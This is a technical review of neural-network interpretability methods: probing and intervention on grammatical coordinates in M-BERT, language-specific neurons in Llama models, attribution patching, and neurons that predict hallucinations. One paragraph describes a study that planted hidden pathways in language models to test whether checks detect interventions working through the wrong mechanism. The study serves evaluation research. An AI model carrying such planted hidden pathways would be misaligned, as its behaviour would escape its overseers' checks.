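Researchers usually evaluated a ranking by training a probe on its top k coordinates and reporting the accuracy, often using the same kind of probe that had produced the ranking. High accuracy could then mean that the ranking was good or that the probe was, which is the first of the two pitfalls the paper's title refers to. To distinguish these explanations, Antverg and Belinkov trained both the linear and the Gaussian probe on seven orderings of the coordinates: the three rankings, their reverses, and a random order.

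In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random order, which in turn beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of coordinates. Sometimes the Gaussian probe, given enough coordinates in random or even worst-first order, beat the linear probe on the linear ranking's best coordinates. In other combinations the linear probe beat the Gaussian one in the same way, and the Gaussian probe occasionally did worse than always guessing the most common label.

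The probes alone can explain both results. The Gaussian probe memorised more on control tasks with random labels, and memorising helps with parts of speech because many of the words are pronouns, determiners and other members of small fixed sets. Where the Gaussian probe failed, few or none of the informative coordinates followed a bell curve.

With the probe held fixed, the Gaussian ranking was best for small sets of coordinates, even with the linear probe. The linear ranking was better for large sets. Ranking by difference in means usually did worse than both.

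### Zeroing and shifting

The second pitfall is that a probe can read information the model doesn't use. To test whether M-BERT uses the information, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top k coordinates of a word's representation at one layer, ran the remaining layers, and checked which word M-BERT predicted in that position. They left every word visible, so the correct prediction was the word already there. They did this in English, Spanish and French, the languages for which they had software to analyse the predicted words.

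They measured the error rate and the share of predictions that kept the word but switched the attribute. I will call these predictions *switches*. In a test of tense, "made" in place of "makes" is a switch, but "make" and "prepared" are just errors.

One intervention set the chosen coordinates to zero. The other shifted them:

hⱼ → hⱼ + αⱼ (m′ⱼ − mⱼ)

Here mⱼ is the coordinate's average over words with the current label (say, feminine) and m′ⱼ its average over words with the other label. If αⱼ were 1, the shift would take an average feminine word exactly to the masculine average. Antverg and Belinkov used 8 for the top-ranked coordinate, with smaller values further down the ranking and 0 for the last, so the shift moves the top coordinates far past the other gender's average. They had tried maximum values from 1 to 12. Low ones produced few switches, and high ones produced more switches but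 also more unrelated errors.

For Spanish gender at layer 2, zeroing the 50 coordinates with the largest difference in means led to errors in 1 percent of predictions, none of which were the right word in the wrong gender. Shifting the same coordinates led to errors in 49 percent of predictions. About three quarters of these errors, or 37 percent of all predictions, were the right word in the wrong gender. General damage to the representation would be unlikely to produce this error so often, so this is good evidence that the 50 coordinates can control gender in M-BERT's output.

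In most combinations, Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 coordinates at layer 2, or 200 to 300 at the later layers, without raising the error rate. After they zeroed 600 or 700, M-BERT mostly predicted meaningless punctuation. Zeroing the worst-ranked coordinates first sometimes worked better than zeroing the best-ranked first. From this intervention alone, a researcher could easily have concluded that none of the rankings picked out relevant coordinates.

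The word is visible in this test, so M-BERT mainly has to reproduce it. The 50 coordinates may matter because they distinguish "rojo" from "roja", whether or not M-BERT also uses them to make an adjective agree with its noun. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) tested agreement directly and found that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number to choose the right verb form, and that it encodes number separately for nouns and verbs.

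### Why zeroing can miss what shifting reveals

Suppose each of ten coordinates is +1 for a feminine word and −1 for a masculine one, and later layers produce the feminine form if the sum of the coordinates is positive and the masculine form if it is negative. A feminine word has a sum of 10.

| Intervention on a feminine word | Sum | Form produced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | feminine |
| Set nine coordinates to 0 | 1 | feminine |
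| Set six coordinates to −1 | −2 | masculine |
| Shift one coordinate by 8 times the difference (from 1 to −15) | −6 | masculine |

Zeroing a coordinate removes only some of the evidence for "feminine", and the rest is still enough to produce the feminine form. Shifting adds evidence for "masculine". The last row shows the drawback of a large shift. No single coordinate could change the form at values that actually occur, but pushing one far enough can. Antverg and Belinkov's result with a factor of 8 therefore shows that the output responds to these 50 coordinates, but not that their ordinary variation is enough to decide the gender.

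In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) proves the general version for an idealised network in which contributions add up. Replacing a component's value with its value on another input changes the output in proportion to how much its value differs between the two inputs, while deleting the component changes the output in proportion to its value on the current input. Neither effect limits the size of the other, and Khemais constructs pairs of inputs for which replacing any one component flips the decision but deleting one never does.

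The reverse can happen too, as with neuron C in the toy network. Zeroing a coordinate that is high for both feminine and masculine words makes a large change that has little to do with gender. This may be why Antverg and Belinkov got punctuation instead of switches when they zeroed many coordinates.

Redundancy, as in the OR gate described earlier, is also a problem for the older work on image networks. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) criticises that work for relying on ablating single units.

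Zero is a questionable choice of value because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component. The obvious alternative is the component's average, but Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average did more damage than setting them to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods across several language models. The resulting drops in grammatical accuracy had correlations of 0.988 or more in five models whose average activations were close to zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages often aren't.

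The same paper shows why a matched random control is needed. Setting the 1 percent of units most associated with a grammatical phenomenon to their mean values lowered accuracy by an average of 7.88 points, but doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) mainly replaces a neuron's activation with its value on a paired input, because replacing it with zero or an average can push activations outside their usual distribution.

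### The weakest ranking under probes did best under intervention

Antverg and Belinkov compared the three rankings by shifting more and more coordinates until the share of switches stopped rising. Their results for M-BERT at layer 2 are below, with the number of shifted coordinates in brackets.

| Attribute | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Difference in means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English number | 4% (70) | 2% (60) | 6% (90) |
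| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish tense | 20% (110) | 15% (140) | 27% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| French number | 19% (110) | 9% (150) | 25% (60) |
| French tense | 10% (110) | 1% (90) | 13% (70) |
| French gender | 17% (80) | 17% (80) | 22% (60) |

Across all three layers, the difference in means gave the most switches in 19 of 24 cases, usually with fewer coordinates. The linear ranking gave the most in the other five. The Gaussian ranking, which had given probes the best small sets, generally gave the fewest. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same.

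How well a probe could read grammar from a set of coordinates was a poor guide to how much effect shifting them would have. Yet the ranking that worked best was the simplest measure of separation, so separation can evidently be a good way to find candidates.

However, I think the comparison overstates the advantage of ranking coordinates by difference in means. Each coordinate is shifted in proportion to its difference in means, so the coordinates this ranking puts first also get the largest shifts. A coordinate with a small difference and an even smaller spread is excellent for a probe but barely moves. The reversed ranking could hardly have affected the output, and didn't, because its top coordinates have almost no difference in means and so barely move. A fairer test would move every set of coordinates the same total distance.

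The difference in means also has a smaller lead over the linear ranking in other models. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, it gave more switches in 11 cases and fewer in 8, with 5 ties. For English tense at layer 7, its switch rate was 9 percent, compared with 34 percent for the linear ranking.

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) found the opposite order in the Pythia models, a family of English language models. They looked for whole directions in the residual stream and swapped the activation along each direction between two sentences that differed in one grammatical feature. Directions from linear probes had more effect than the difference in means at all nine model sizes. At one billion parameters, the effects were 3.66 and 3.17 in log odds, compared with 0.03 for a random direction.

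*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) found that the difference-in-means ranking was the most consistent with the others. That doesn't show it is the better ranking, because rankings can agree on neurons that the model doesn't use.

### Whether the intervention did what it was meant to do

An intervention on gender may fail to change the model's representation of gender, or it may change other properties as well. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both problems. They train separate validation probes and apply them to the activations after the intervention. *Completeness* is how closely the probe's output for the target property matches the intended output. *Selectivity*, in a new sense of the word, is how little the outputs for other properties change. *Reliability* is the harmonic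 mean of the two, so an intervention that does nothing scores zero despite perfect selectivity.

They tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the verb should agree with "boy". The target property was the number of the subject, and the property to leave alone was the number of the nearer noun, "keys". These are the final-layer scores for three of their six methods, each at its most reliable setting:

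| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlterRep (shifts number to the other value) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (shifts number using a nonlinear probe's gradient) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP (removes number) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

AlterRep and INLP share the same linear classifiers, so the gap between them comes from how they apply the classifiers. INLP removes a property, and Canby and colleagues suggest that removal has no natural counterpart. One can replace "boy" with "boys", but no English noun lacks number, so neither the model nor the validation probes have had to process one. INLP's low score may therefore come partly from applying the probes to unfamiliar activations. More reliable interventions tended to change BERT's verb choices more. No method was reliable at every layer, and the nonlinear ones did better than AlterRep up to layer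 9.

These experiments changed directions across the whole representation rather than a chosen set of coordinates, and covered one model and one task. They do support Antverg and Belinkov's preference for shifting over deleting. But a complete shift can still change the output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions, including shifts along a difference in means, produce activations unlike any the model normally has. This is harmless if the discrepancy doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a normally inactive pathway that happens to give the expected answer. Shifts of up to eight times the natural difference clearly run this risk.

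Checking that the new activation lies close to natural ones may not help. Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in language models and tested whether measures of distance from natural activations could identify the interventions that succeeded through those pathways. On a gender task, their AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing. Liu's own detector reached 0.82 or more when the hidden pathway pushed individual units outside their usual range.

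Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) also found a gap between reading and using grammar in larger models. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, they used sparse autoencoders to study Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Some features that strongly affected a grammar probe had no similar effect on the text the model wrote. Raising a single feature was often enough to change the gender, number or tense of a translation, though they typically had to raise it beyond any value they had observed.

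## Language neurons in Llama 2

The grammar experiments changed coordinates of the residual stream. Research on language neurons instead examines hidden units of the MLP, and tests whether a model has neurons for a whole language, such as French, Chinese or Vietnamese, rather than for gender or tense. Much of this research uses Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. Its training text was 89.7 percent English, 0.13 percent Chinese and 0.08 percent Vietnamese.

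### Selecting neurons by how often they fire

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a score called LAPE, short for language activation probability entropy. They ran Llama 2 on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages and counted how often each neuron fired. By "fired" they mean that the gate factor of the activation, SiLU(gⱼ · x), was positive. Let pₖ be the share of tokens in language k on which a neuron fires. Dividing each pₖ by the sum over all seven languages gives shares qₖ that add up to 1, and then

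LAPE = −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ

This is the entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly they are spread. It is 0 if the neuron fires in only one language, and ln 7, or about 1.95, if it fires equally often in all seven. Tang and colleagues kept the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy. Some invented neurons show what this picks out:

| Firing rates | LAPE |
| --- | --- |
| 60% in Chinese, 2% in each other language | 0.75 |
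| 6% in Chinese, 0.2% in each other language | 0.75 |
| 90% in Chinese, 50% in each other language | 1.92 |
| 0% in English, 60% in each other language | 1.79 |

The first two neurons have the same score because the score depends only on the proportions. To exclude neurons that hardly ever fire, like the second, Tang and colleagues also required a minimum firing rate in at least one language (51.5 percent in the largest model). The last two neurons clearly distinguish one language from the rest, but their entropy is close to the maximum, so LAPE does not select them.

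### What happened when Tang and colleagues switched them off

The researchers set the selected neurons to zero and first measured perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to the words that come next. In the 7-billion-parameter model, switching off one language's neurons mainly raised the perplexity of text in that language. The exceptions were Chinese and Japanese, which shared about a quarter of their neurons, and switching off either set affected both languages.

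Tang and colleagues selected about 23,000 neurons in the 70-billion-parameter model. They had this model answer questions in six languages, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10.

| Language | No neurons off | Random neurons off | That language's neurons off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 |
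| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 |

Turning off random neurons made little difference, so the number of neurons turned off doesn't explain the damage by itself. The damage also extended beyond the target language. When the French neurons were off, the Spanish score fell to 2.29. When the Chinese neurons were off, one answer in simplified Chinese turned into a mixture of traditional characters and English phrases.

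Activating the neurons also changed the output language. The model often replied in the wrong language, and only 40 percent of its answers to Indonesian questions were in Indonesian. Raising the Indonesian neurons to their average activation on Indonesian text increased this to 99 percent. For these languages, neurons selected purely by firing rate can therefore change the output in both directions.

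### Selecting neurons by relevance

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, objected that a neuron may fire often in a language without being necessary for it. Their method instead starts from the model's output and works backwards, assigning each neuron a relevance based on its contribution. Suppose an output score is 10 because one neuron contributed 6 and another contributed 4. The method gives these neurons relevances of 6 and 4, then divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same from layer to layer.

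This is simple for sums, but the nonlinear parts of a transformer need special rules. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) holds the attention weights, the rescaling factors and the soft switch inside SiLU at their values for the current prompt, which leaves a mostly linear computation. Where two varying quantities multiply, as in a gated neuron, each gets half the credit.

A neuron that separates languages perfectly but has no effect on later layers gets no relevance, which is a clear advantage over firing rates. CRANE doesn't simply rank neurons by relevance, though. Le and Li calculate each neuron's relevance on many texts in a language, then the kurtosis of those values:

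kurtosis = average of (R − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

R is the relevance on one text, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all the texts. Kurtosis is high when a few texts have extreme values. CRANE selects neurons with high kurtosis in the target language and low kurtosis in the others.

This seems a strange choice, because kurtosis doesn't depend on the size of the relevance. A neuron with a relevance of 10 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 98. If we replace the 10 with 0.001, the kurtosis is still 98. A neuron with a relevance of 4 on half the texts and 6 on the other half matters on every text, but its kurtosis is only 1. Le and Li use the selection only to find candidates, which they then test by masking (setting the neurons' outputs to zero).

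### Testing the two selections on multiple-choice questions

Le and Li tested Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions in English (MMLU), Chinese (C-Eval) and Vietnamese (Belebele). For comparison, they masked random sets of neurons of the same size. The table gives the share of correct answers for some of the sets.

| Masked neurons | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
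| None | 0.4579 | 0.3470 | 0.3722 | |
| LAPE, English | 0.4576 | 0.3351 | 0.3711 | 0.001 |
| CRANE, English | 0.3483 | 0.2801 | 0.2811 | 0.333 |
| Random, matched to English | 0.4249 | 0.3180 | 0.3678 | 0.127 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 0.3517 | 0.2816 | 0.2233 | 0.475 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 0.4366 | 0.3314 | 0.3344 | 0.078 |
| Random, matched to Chinese | 0.4375 | 0.3165 | 0.3600 | 0.153 |

Masking the English neurons that LAPE identified had almost no effect on the model's English, and masking random neurons did more damage. Masking the English neurons that CRANE identified did far more damage than either.

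The last column is a score that Le and Li call LangSpec-F1. It combines two quantities:

precision = drop in the target language / (drop in the target language + largest drop in another language)

recall = drop in the target language / original accuracy in that language

For CRANE's English neurons, English accuracy fell by 0.1096. The largest drop in another language was 0.0911, in Vietnamese. Precision is the English drop divided by the sum of these two drops, 0.1096/0.2007 = 0.546. Recall is 0.1096/0.4579 = 0.239. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 0.333.

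A precision of 0.5 means that scores in another language fell exactly as much as in the target language, so 0.546 is weak evidence that these are English neurons. The comparison also favours English, because its scores started higher and could fall further. All three tests offer four options, so guessing would score 0.25. Masking removed 53 percent of the model's margin over guessing in English, 69 percent in Chinese and 75 percent in Vietnamese. Masking CRANE's Vietnamese neurons lowered English scores almost as much as masking its English neurons did.

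Masking the Chinese neurons lowered accuracy in Vietnamese and English more than in Chinese, and these neurons scored below the random set. CRANE's best result is for Vietnamese, where masking reduced accuracy to about chance and did less damage to the other two languages. Le and Li have good evidence that CRANE finds neurons that affect the model's performance, but much weaker evidence that it assigns them to the right language.

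One reason may be that some neurons matter for many kinds of text, not just one language. *Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) excludes the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest overall activation before selecting any, because removing them harms all kinds of text. CRANE has no such step.

### How both results can hold

The surprising MMLU result doesn't contradict the original ablations, because Tang and colleagues didn't report written answers in English. LAPE also selects very few English neurons. Tang and colleagues found 95 in Llama 2 7B, compared with 583 for Chinese and 836 for Vietnamese.

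Le and Li don't state how many neurons they masked. Masking random neurons lowered the model's MMLU score by 3.3 points, which would be surprising if they had masked only 95 of 352,000, so their random set was probably much larger. If the LAPE set was equally large, masking it may have done less damage because LAPE avoids neurons that fire in every language. A random set includes many of these neurons, and MMLU may depend on them. A fairer control would match the neurons' activity as well as their number.

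The same kind of neuron selection can also look important or unimportant depending on the task. Every word of a text affects perplexity, whereas a multiple-choice test only requires the model to rank one option above the others. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on English versions of two tasks, then zeroed its LAPE neurons. On the first task, classifying whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy barely changed, falling from 80.5 to 79.8 percent in Vietnamese and from 75.0 to 74.4 percent in Hindi. On the second, answering questions about a passage, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 41 to 32 percent in Vietnamese and from 38 to 23 percent in Hindi.

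The task doesn't fully explain these results. Le and Li also graded written answers from Llama 2 7B, and masking LAPE's Vietnamese neurons *raised* the Vietnamese score from 1.93 to 2.26. This may be noise, since both scores are near the bottom of a ten-point scale. But masking CRANE's English neurons lowered the Chinese score from 2.37 to 1.24, more than masking its Chinese neurons did (to 1.47). Tang and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model that wrote better to begin with, and they switched off thousands of neurons per language.

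Armstrong and colleagues found that masking neurons selected only by their activations can severely damage a model's predictions in one language. They measured each neuron's average absolute activation on English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. For each category, they masked the 2 percent of neurons with the largest share of their activation in that category. In Mistral 7B, an open model, masking the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese text by 8.58 more than masking random neurons did. Loss is the average negative log-probability of the next token, so perplexity was over 5,000 times as high. The difference in loss on English text was only 0.013.

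The method failed for academic subjects. A probe could tell biomedical questions from quantitative ones and those on other subjects with over 85 percent accuracy. But no neuron had more than 60 percent of its activation in one subject, and masking neurons did little damage specific to any subject. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that languages develop their own neurons because they share few tokens in the training data, whereas biology and physics questions share most of their words.

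### Language or script

If tokens are what matters, a neuron for Hindi may be a neuron for the Devanagari script. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* by writing the same sentences in Latin letters and running LAPE again. For most languages, fewer than 30 percent of the neurons selected for either version were selected for both, and almost none of the neurons selected for the romanised text were also selected for English.

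Script is a confound, but it may also be part of the cause, since writing Hindi normally requires Devanagari. Tang and colleagues' experiments can't distinguish a neuron that helps produce the script from one that helps produce the language.

Shuffling the words of each sentence changed the selection much less. In Llama 3.2 1B, zeroing the Hindi neurons that LAPE selected both before and after shuffling multiplied perplexity by 2.79, compared with 1.06 for random neurons. Zeroing those it selected only before shuffling multiplied perplexity by 1.08. So neurons in the same LAPE set can have very different effects on perplexity.

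### English neurons that go quiet in English

LAPE finds so few English neurons partly because it looks for neurons that fire in a language, not for neurons that stop firing. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full distribution of a neuron's gate activations in each language and selects the neuron if one language's distribution hardly overlaps with the others. This method can find a neuron whose activation is always positive but higher in French, or always negative but lower in Japanese, even though both neurons have the same firing rate in every language.

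In Llama 3.1 8B, the method found 188 English neurons, compared with LAPE's 61. About 70 percent of the 188 had a negative average on English text. This pattern is nearly unique to English. In three models, between 63 and 72 percent of the English neurons had a negative average in their own language, compared with at most 9 percent of the neurons for any other language.

The name "English neurons" is slightly misleading. The 188 neurons had an average activation of 0.05 in English and 0.69 in the other languages, so a better description of many of them is "active in every language except English". They resemble the last row of the invented table, which LAPE does not select.

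Zeroing the 188 neurons raised the loss on English text by only 0.011, since most were already near zero. Replacing their activations with their average in the other languages raised it by 1.466. This larger increase comes mostly from switching neurons on, so it shows that activating them can disrupt English, not that the model needs them for English. Applying either method to LAPE's 61 neurons raised the loss by 0.004.

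A replacement like this could raise the loss simply by moving activations a long way. As a control, the researchers moved the activations of random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. Averaged over all seven languages, this raised the loss by 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons.

The researchers also steered the model from one language to another while it was writing. Steering the neurons with negative averages changed English output to the intended language 75 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for LAPE's English neurons. In the opposite direction, from another language into English, steering with LAPE's English neurons worked about 97 percent of the time. These neurons are thus close to sufficient for producing English but not necessary for it. If the same is true of Llama 2, it would explain why masking them left MMLU unchanged.

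LAPE's selection did have some effect on multiple-choice questions in this newer model. Replacing its neurons' activations with their averages in other languages lowered multiple-choice scores in the target language by 2.75 points, averaged over seven languages, and scores on written maths problems by 6.96 points in five. The same replacement with the new selection lowered scores by 4.94 and 9.44 points.

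### Attribution as a forecast of an intervention

Relevance is one of several attribution methods. The basic version, attribution patching, multiplies activation change by sensitivity, as described earlier, and requires only ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass. It is more closely related to causation than separation is, because it accounts for the path from the neuron to the output. But it only predicts the effect of an intervention, since it doesn't involve changing the activation and rerunning the model.

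The forecast can be badly wrong when the sensitivity changes during the intervention. Suppose an attention head compares two tokens, and one scores 10 higher than the other. The softmax function gives the higher-scoring token an attention weight of 0.99995, where the slope is only 0.000045. If an intervention lowers the lead by 12, the straight-line forecast is that the weight will fall by about 0.0005, but it actually falls by 0.88. This is one of the two failures that Kramár and colleagues found. They reduced it by recalculating the softmax exactly and approximating only what comes after it.

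Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to nonlinear steps after the component. The curvature of the neuron's own activation function was almost unrelated to the curvature of the whole network's response, and using it as a correction made the estimates worse. They instead calculate the second-order term for the whole network:

Δy ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in activation, g the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives. If the second term is about as large as the first, even the sign of the original estimate may be wrong. Using several small steps rather than one reduced the error by up to 82 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) instead uses real interventions on a few components to correct the estimates for the rest.

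Relevance rules often predict the effects of interventions better than plain gradients do. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both against real interventions on the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, using a task where the model must identify who receives an object. The correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for gradients and 0.956 for relevance. These estimates were for whole MLP outputs, not single neurons. Even exact effects of single neurons may not sum to the effect of masking hundreds at once, as Le and Li did, because the neurons can interact.

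Arora and colleagues applied relevance to single neurons to study subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used 300 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and ranked neurons by the size of their attribution scores, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two neurons. They then tested the ranking on 40 new pairs by running the original model with average activations in place of the real ones. The figure of about a hundred neurons for controlling the verb comes from this test. Keeping only the top two hundred or so neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and ablating them removed nearly all of it.

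This is much stronger evidence than CRANE's for English. The paired sentences have few possible confounds, whereas texts in two languages differ in almost every word. The test also measures the specific behaviour the neurons are supposed to explain.

Attribution still produced some wrong candidates. When the same researchers asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they picked 23 high-scoring neurons with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer as their descriptions suggested, but steering the sixth, a group of neurons for the concept of a state, left it unchanged.

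## Hallucination neurons

A language model hallucinates when it gives a fluent answer that is false or unsupported. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1 percent of a model's MLP neurons are enough to predict when this happens. They named these neurons H-Neurons and concluded that the neurons also influence the model's behaviour.

Such work can claim *prediction* (we can use the activations to predict whether an answer is false) and *effect* (changing the activations changes what the model does). It can also claim *localisation*, meaning that the model produces the behaviour in these neurons rather than in others.

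### From ten answers to a list of neurons

Gao and colleagues started with TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. They had the model answer each question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. They kept a question only if the model answered correctly all ten times, or answered wrongly all ten times without ever saying it didn't know. This left 1,000 always-right and 1,000 always-wrong questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o then marked the tokens that contained the answer, such as "Paris" in "The capital is Paris".

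The filter makes the labels reliable, but it removes the questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, which would have allowed a comparison between true and false answers to the same question. The two groups so contain different questions, and the ones a model always gets wrong are probably about more obscure subjects. A neuron that responds to rare names could separate the groups without having anything to do with error.

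For every neuron and token, the researchers then calculated a score called CETT:

CETTⱼ = |aⱼ| × ‖wⱼ‖ / ‖MLP(x)‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The numerator is the length of the vector that neuron j adds to the residual stream, and the denominator is the length of the vector that its whole layer adds. The researchers averaged each neuron's score over the answer tokens and, separately, over all the other tokens, so the 2,000 responses gave 4,000 lists of scores. Only the 1,000 lists from the answer tokens of false answers got the label 1. The other 3,000 got 0, to exclude neurons that are active during any answer or any text.

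Finally, they trained a logistic regression to predict the label from the scores of all neurons at once. It minimises

prediction error + λ × Σⱼ |θⱼ|

where θⱼ is the weight on neuron j. The second term is the L1 penalty described earlier, and λ sets its strength. The H-Neurons are those left with a positive weight. They made up between 0.001 and 0.035 percent of all neurons in six models, which comes to about nine neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and 160 in Mistral 7B.

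### What CETT leaves out

Gao and colleagues describe CETT as a measure of "causal efficacy", but its formula doesn't involve the model's answer. CETT compares the size of a neuron's output with the size of its layer's total output. A neuron can score highly even if later layers don't use its output or other neurons cancel it. Suppose a layer has three neurons, which write (10, 0), (−10, 0) and (0, 1). Their total is (0, 1), which has length 1, so their CETT scores are 10, 10 and 1. Removing the first two neurons together would leave the layer's output unchanged.

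A neuron's CETT score can also change when its own output doesn't, because the score's denominator is the length of the vector the whole layer writes. If that length is 10 during true answers and 5 during false ones, a neuron with the same activation throughout has twice the score during false answers. The regression could then select it as a hallucination neuron.

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared CETT with a simpler score, the gate factor of the activation, in three medical language models and Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on each score detected wrong answers almost equally well, usually within 0.003 AUROC of each other. But the 50 neurons ranked highest by CETT and the 50 ranked highest by the gate factor had only one to four neurons in common.

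### How well the neurons predict

Gao and colleagues tested their classifiers on one new answer per question and compared them with classifiers trained on the same number of random neurons. The table gives accuracy on TriviaQA and on questions about invented things, such as who makes a medicine that doesn't exist.

| Model | TriviaQA, random | TriviaQA, H-Neurons | Invented, random | Invented, H-Neurons |
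| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 61.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% | 91.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 61.1% | 81.0% | 57.4% | 86.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.0% | 76.9% | 56.9% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2% | 83.6% | 58.2% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1% | 70.1% | 50.6% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.4% | 82.7% | 69.6% | 96.7% |

On TriviaQA, the H-Neurons scored 14 to 20 points higher than random neurons. They also scored higher in every model on biomedical questions (by 7 to 17 points) and on questions people had typed into a search engine (by 8 to 15).

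The results on made-up entities are less consistent. In Mistral 7B, random neurons reached 80.9 percent, so almost any 160 neurons carry much of the information. In Llama 3.1 8B, the roughly nine H-Neurons did worse than random ones, so whatever they detect in trivia questions doesn't carry over to made-up entities.

Cavus and colleagues repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, its medical version, and the neurons they found again detected hallucinations. In Gemma, nine neurons gave an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, eight gave 0.974 on biomedical questions from the BioASQ dataset, and four gave 0.628 on search questions. Cavus and colleagues describe their margins on the first two datasets as larger than the original ones, but the margins measure different things, because they subtracted 0.5 from an AUROC, whereas Gao and colleagues subtracted the accuracy of random neurons from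 that of the H-Neurons.

How far the prediction generalises depends on what counts as a hallucination. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained sparse classifiers in six domains, including law, finance and computer code, on five models. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 when they applied a classifier to a different one. They conclude that each domain has its own hallucination neurons. However, several of their tasks don't ask for facts. A model that misjudges the sentiment of a financial headline or overlooks a security flaw in code has made a mistake but hasn't invented anything. Classifiers transferred better between datasets of factual questions. Cavus and colleagues' TriviaQA classifier reached 0.868 on BioASQ, higher than on TriviaQA itself.

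Some of Vaddi and Vaddi's classifiers scored far below chance when tested on a different domain from the one they were trained on. In one model, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this as evidence that some neurons predict errors in one domain and correct answers in another. A simpler possible explanation is that the classifier detects which option the model chose. If "yes" is usually wrong in the training task and usually right in the test task, such a classifier would do well on the first and worse than chance on the second.

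### A probe that may recognise the dataset

Vankadaru and colleagues reported AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.86 for probes on a single layer. In every model they tested, a probe on 500 random neurons from the same layer came within 0.007 of the best probe. Choosing neurons by how well they separate the answers helped mainly when the probe used fewer than about 50 neurons. This fits the original result, since most of Gao and colleagues' sets were small. Vankadaru and colleagues take these results to mean that the hallucination signal is spread over many neurons.

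There is a simpler explanation for part of this. The probes learned from four datasets pooled together, and the models' error rates differed enormously between them. Meditron 7B, one of the medical models, got 74 percent of one set of medical exam questions wrong, but only 5 percent of a set of automatically generated research questions. Suppose a score recognised only which dataset a question came from, and ranked questions by that dataset's error rate. The published counts allow us to work out how well it would do:

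| Model | AUROC from the dataset alone | AUROC of the probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| BioMistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.86 |

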